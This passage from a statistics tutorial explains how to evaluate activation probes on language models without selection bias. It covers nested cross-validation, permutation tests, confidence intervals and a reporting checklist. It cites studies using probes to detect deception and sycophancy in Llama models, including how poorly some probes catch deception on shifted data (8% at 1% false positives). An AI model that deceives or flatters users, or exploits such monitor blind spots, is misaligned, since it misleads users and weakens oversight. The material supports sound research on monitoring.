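With five outer folds, the researcher first sets aside 20 rows and divides the other 80 into five inner folds of 16. For each of the 160 candidates, the researcher fits a scaler and a probe on 64 rows, scores the probe on the remaining 16, repeats this for the other inner folds and averages the five scores. The researcher then refits the candidate with the highest average on all 80 rows, with a new scaler, and scores it on the 20 rows set aside. If the claim involves accuracy, the researcher also has to choose the threshold using the 80 rows. The researcher repeats the whole procedure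 four more times, setting aside a different 20 rows each time.

Each round takes 160 × 5 = 800 fits to choose a candidate and one more to refit it, so the five rounds take 5 × 801 = 4,005 fits. The final probe comes from a separate run of the inner search and refit on all 100 rows, which adds 801 fits and brings the total to 4,806. This is practical when the activations are already stored.

The average of the five outer scores estimates how well the search over these 160 candidates works when it has 80 rows to learn from. Each round may choose a different layer, so the average usually describes several probes. The final probe is different again, because it is made using every available row. The average is a reasonable forecast of its performance, but it can't show whether the final search happened to pick a poor layer. A researcher who needs a guarantee for one particular probe has to collect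 new test rows. It helps to report the layer and penalty chosen in each round, because a search that picks layer 17 five times is more trustworthy than one that switches between layers 4 and 30.

### Permutation tests and the number of layers

When a dataset is small and has many features, it can also be unclear whether there is any signal at all. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, studied 100 requests whose framing conflicted mildly with common values. Llama-3.3-70B asked for clarification or otherwise failed to engage with 42 of them and answered the other 58 substantively. The probe had to predict which requests the model would engage with from its activations at the last token of the prompt, using 8,192 features per request.

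Jalal-Kamali used five-fold cross-validation and chose the penalty in a second layer of cross-validation inside each fold. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, for which chance is 0.5. A permutation test then measured what the same pipeline achieves on meaningless labels. It shuffles the 100 labels, reruns the whole procedure and repeats this B times. The p-value is

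(1 + number of shuffled runs that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 200 shuffles per layer, the smallest possible value is 1/201, or about 0.005.

The probe covered every fourth layer, 20 in all. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.63 at layer 0 to 0.74 at layer 20 and stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 from layer 36 to layer 76. From layer 16 onward, it was higher with the real labels than in any of the 200 runs with shuffled labels.

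The nested search prevents selection bias from choosing the penalty but not from choosing the layer. The abstract reports the highest of 20 scores, 0.87. This makes little difference, because the lowest layer on the plateau scores less than 0.04 below the peak, about one standard error for 100 items. Choosing both the layer and the penalty inside each outer fold would have removed this bias from the headline figure.

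The significance tests have the same gap. Jalal-Kamali tested every layer separately but describes a correction for multiple tests only when comparing the models' behaviour. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of layers, which gives 0.0025. No layer could have passed that threshold, however strong its signal, because 200 shuffles can't produce a p-value below 0.005. The test would need at least 399 shuffles.

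A better method works with the same number of shuffles. The researcher applies each shuffled set of labels to all 20 layers, records only the highest score, and compares the real peak with these 200 maxima. This accounts for both the search over layers and the similarity between neighbouring layers. The main result would almost certainly pass this test. If balanced accuracies on random labels have a standard deviation of about 0.05, the best of 20 independent layers would average about 0.6.

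Jung and colleagues had the same problem in a secondary analysis with 1,300 tests and 10,000 resamples. As they note, no test could reach significance, because the smallest possible p-value, 1/10,001, was above the first limit of 0.05/1,300. Anyone planning such an analysis can calculate the required number of resamples in advance, which here is 25,999.

A small p-value shows that the labels are related to the activations, but not that the reported score is right. If the researcher repeats a leaky search on every shuffle, the shuffled runs get the same advantage, so the p-value can still be valid while the score is too high. The p-value also doesn't identify what the probe detects. Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on a much smaller model that had not written any of the responses, and that probe reached 0.72, so part of the signal comes from how ambiguous the prompts are. Where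 rows come in pairs, the shuffling must also preserve the pairs, for example by swapping labels only within them.

### Choosing a layer on training data, and testing elsewhere

Cross-validation can also replace the validation split, with a separate test split still held out. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compared probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) in Llama-3.1-8B. Their training data consist largely of contrasting pairs, such as the same true fact stated by an assistant told to be honest and by one told to be deceptive. They set aside 20% of the data for testing, ran five-fold cross-validation on the rest with a difference-of-means probe at each of the 32 layers, and kept the earliest layer with the highest AUROC.

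The paper describes its folds as "pair-aware", presumably because both members of a pair stay on the same side of each split, but doesn't explain how they were built.

The highest cross-validation scores were 1.000, 0.949 and 0.940 for the three behaviours. On the held-out 20%, the same kind of probe at the same layers scored 1.000, 0.962 and 0.928. The held-out scores are not systematically lower, so the search over layers caused little visible selection bias here.

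They also tested the probes on a different kind of data, such as real conversations instead of synthetic prompts. The table gives their results for logistic regression averaged over tokens. The last two columns show the share of positives that the probe detects at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Behaviour | Chosen layer | AUROC, same kind of data | AUROC, other data | Caught, same kind | Caught, other data |
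|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | 0.706 | too few negatives | 8% |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.993 | 0.774 | 86% | 5% |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.970 | 0.825 | 79% | 5% |

The other data was not used to choose the layer, so these drops measure how much performance a developer would lose when moving to unseen data.

Choosing the layer on the other data is tempting when the layers' cross-validation scores on the training data are nearly equal. For deception, every layer from 11 to 20 had a cross-validation AUROC of at least 0.996, so the choice depended largely on the rule about ties. A researcher can instead use two different shifted datasets, one to choose the layer and another for the test. Von Klinski and colleagues effectively did this when they chose layers on role-play data. If the developer will have labelled examples from the new source before deployment, some of them can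 serve as validation data, provided the researcher states this in the claim and tests on different examples.

Normalisation statistics should likewise come from the training rows, apart from the exceptions already described for batches and for stored samples of unlabelled traffic.

Bajwa and Poesio also compared five types of probe on the shifted data and named the best for each behaviour. They report all five results with their intervals, so readers can see how close they were. A company that deployed the best probe would need another test set to measure how well it performs.

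### Reporting a full layer curve

A researcher can show readers how a property develops through the layers without contaminating the main result. Jung and colleagues plot the validation scores they used to choose a layer, and take their headline results from that layer. They separately plot the test scores of all layers as an exploratory diagnostic that did not affect the choice.

In the running example, the researcher would mark layer 17 on both curves, report its test score, and keep that choice even if layer 19 scores higher on the test rows. Claiming that layer 19 is best would require new data. If the claim is about the shape of the curve, the researcher should present the whole curve as the result rather than a single layer.

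Each 95% interval around such a curve applies to a single layer. With 32 independent layers, the chance that at least one interval misses its true value would be 81%. Real layers are correlated, so the chance is smaller, but a single outlying layer is still weak evidence. To claim that two particular layers differ, the researcher should resample the test rows and compute the difference between the two scores each time, because both layers are scored on the same easy and hard prompts.

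### How precise a test score is

A probe that scores 0.90 on 200 independent test rows has a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.042. With 2,000 rows, the interval narrows to about ±0.013. If two probes score 0.90 and 0.92 on separate test sets of 200 rows, the difference is therefore within sampling error.

For an AUROC of A with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, a common approximation is

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋),

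with Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

With A = 0.95 and 100 rows in each class, the standard error is about 0.016, so the interval runs from about 0.92 to 0.98. With 1,000 rows in each class, the standard error falls to 0.005.

Measuring a low false-positive rate requires far more negatives. A probe that flags none of 100 harmless prompts could still have a false-positive rate of up to 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false positives. Bajwa and Poesio do not report the detection rate at 1% false positives for test sets with fewer than 100 negatives, because 1% of those negatives would be less than one prompt.

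When the rows are related, the researcher should resample whole groups. In the narrative study, one model's 100 test stories contained 825 scored points for the next event. Jung and colleagues drew stories at random with replacement, kept all points from each drawn story, and recomputed the score thousands of times. For that model, the gain over chance was 0.229, with an interval from 0.203 to 0.256. They did not refit the probes, so the interval covers the choice of test stories but not the variation from training on other stories.

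Confidence intervals are harder to construct for cross-validation scores. Roth withheld half of each tabular dataset, ran five-fold cross-validation on the other half, and computed the usual 95% interval from the standard deviation of the five fold scores divided by √5. Across three algorithms and up to 1,850 datasets, this interval contained the AUROC measured on the withheld half only 55% of the time. Replacing the factor 1.96 with 2.78 to allow for the small number of folds raised this to about 70%. In a follow-up comparison, leaving out the division by √5 raised it to about 87%. The usual formula treats the five scores as independent, although any two of the models share most of their training rows.

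The comparison is somewhat harsh, because the AUROC on the withheld half is also an estimate. If the two halves are equally noisy and independent, an interval that contains the true AUROC 95% of the time will contain the AUROC on the withheld half only about 83% of the time. The naive interval is still clearly too narrow. Nested cross-validation has the same problem, so a researcher should report all the outer scores and not present their standard error as a precise interval.

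### When an error turns up late

The right correction depends on which rows of data influenced which steps. If a researcher has reported the selected model's validation score as a test score, the first correction is to call it a validation score and state how many other candidates the model beat. This requires no new experiments and stops readers from misreading the number, but it doesn't provide the missing estimate of performance on unseen data.

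If the scaler used test rows, the researcher should refit it on the training rows and rerun every later step, including the choice of layer and the threshold. The researcher can reuse the same test rows if nobody used their labels or scores to make choices, because the rerun follows a fixed procedure. The researcher must report the new score even if it is worse, and ideally the old score too.

If test scores guided choices, only new test rows can give an unbiased score for the chosen probe. These rows must come from the population the claim is about, and the calculations above show how many are needed.

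Exposure to the test data is sometimes small enough to measure and disclose. Rathmayr and colleagues combined their probe with another detector and chose the weights from 21 options by their scores on the test data. They disclose this and compare the result with equal weights, which need no tuning. AUROC was 0.9240 with the chosen weights and 0.9236 with equal weights. F1, which depends on the threshold, differed more, at 0.820 with the chosen weights and 0.804 with equal weights.

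They also estimated the selection bias directly. They split the test rows at random into halves, chose the best of 84 combinations of weight and observer model on one half, and scored it on the other. Over 400 such splits, the winning score was too high by 0.002 in AUROC and 0.007 in F1. This estimate covers only the search over those 84 combinations, but by then they had scored about 944 configurations on the test data.

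In 2018, Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis proposed a more systematic correction that bootstraps out-of-sample predictions. For the 160 candidates and 200 validation rows, it has five steps.

1. Make a table with a row for each validation prompt and a column for each candidate, and fill in the predictions. No candidate may have trained on the prompts it predicts. With cross-validation, the predictions come from the folds in which the row was held out.
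2. Draw 200 prompts at random with replacement. On average, about 127 different prompts appear in the draw and 73 do not.
3. Find the candidate with the best score on the drawn prompts.
4. Score that candidate on the prompts left out of the draw.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 1,000 times and average the scores from step 4.

Each time, the winner is chosen on one set of prompts and scored on another, so the noise that helped it win does not inflate its score. For the earlier 32 probes with a true accuracy of 0.80, the corrected estimate averages 0.80 instead of the winner's 0.86. The method needs no new fits because it reuses stored predictions. It tends to be slightly pessimistic because each choice is based on fewer distinct prompts than the original choice.

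The correction covers only the candidates in the table, so it can't account for another token position that a researcher tried earlier if the results were deleted. It also doesn't correct for pooled scaling, so the scaler needs fixing first. Related prompts have to enter or leave each draw together.

Intervals should be computed by resampling the predictions, not the data. Roth tested intervals computed by resampling the rows and then rerunning cross-validation on each sample. For decision trees, these contained the withheld AUROC only 22% of the time. A likely reason is that resampling duplicates rows, so copies of the same row end up in both the training and test folds, and a decision tree can memorise them.

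### A reporting checklist

A reader should be able to find the following in any paper that reports a probe's score:

- The claim, the unit that is new in the test data, and the number of units and rows in each split.
- The rows that supplied the normalisation statistics, and whether the scaler stayed fixed afterwards.
- Every choice that depended on scores, the number of candidates tried, and the data that decided between them.
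- Whether the final probe is a refit, on which rows, and where its threshold came from.
- How often anybody scored the test rows, and what changed afterwards.
- The test score of the chosen configuration, with an interval that allows for related rows.
- For nested cross-validation, all outer scores and the configuration chosen in each fold.
- For permutation tests, the number of shuffles and whether they repeated the search over layers.
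- Any known use of test data, with an estimate of its effect.
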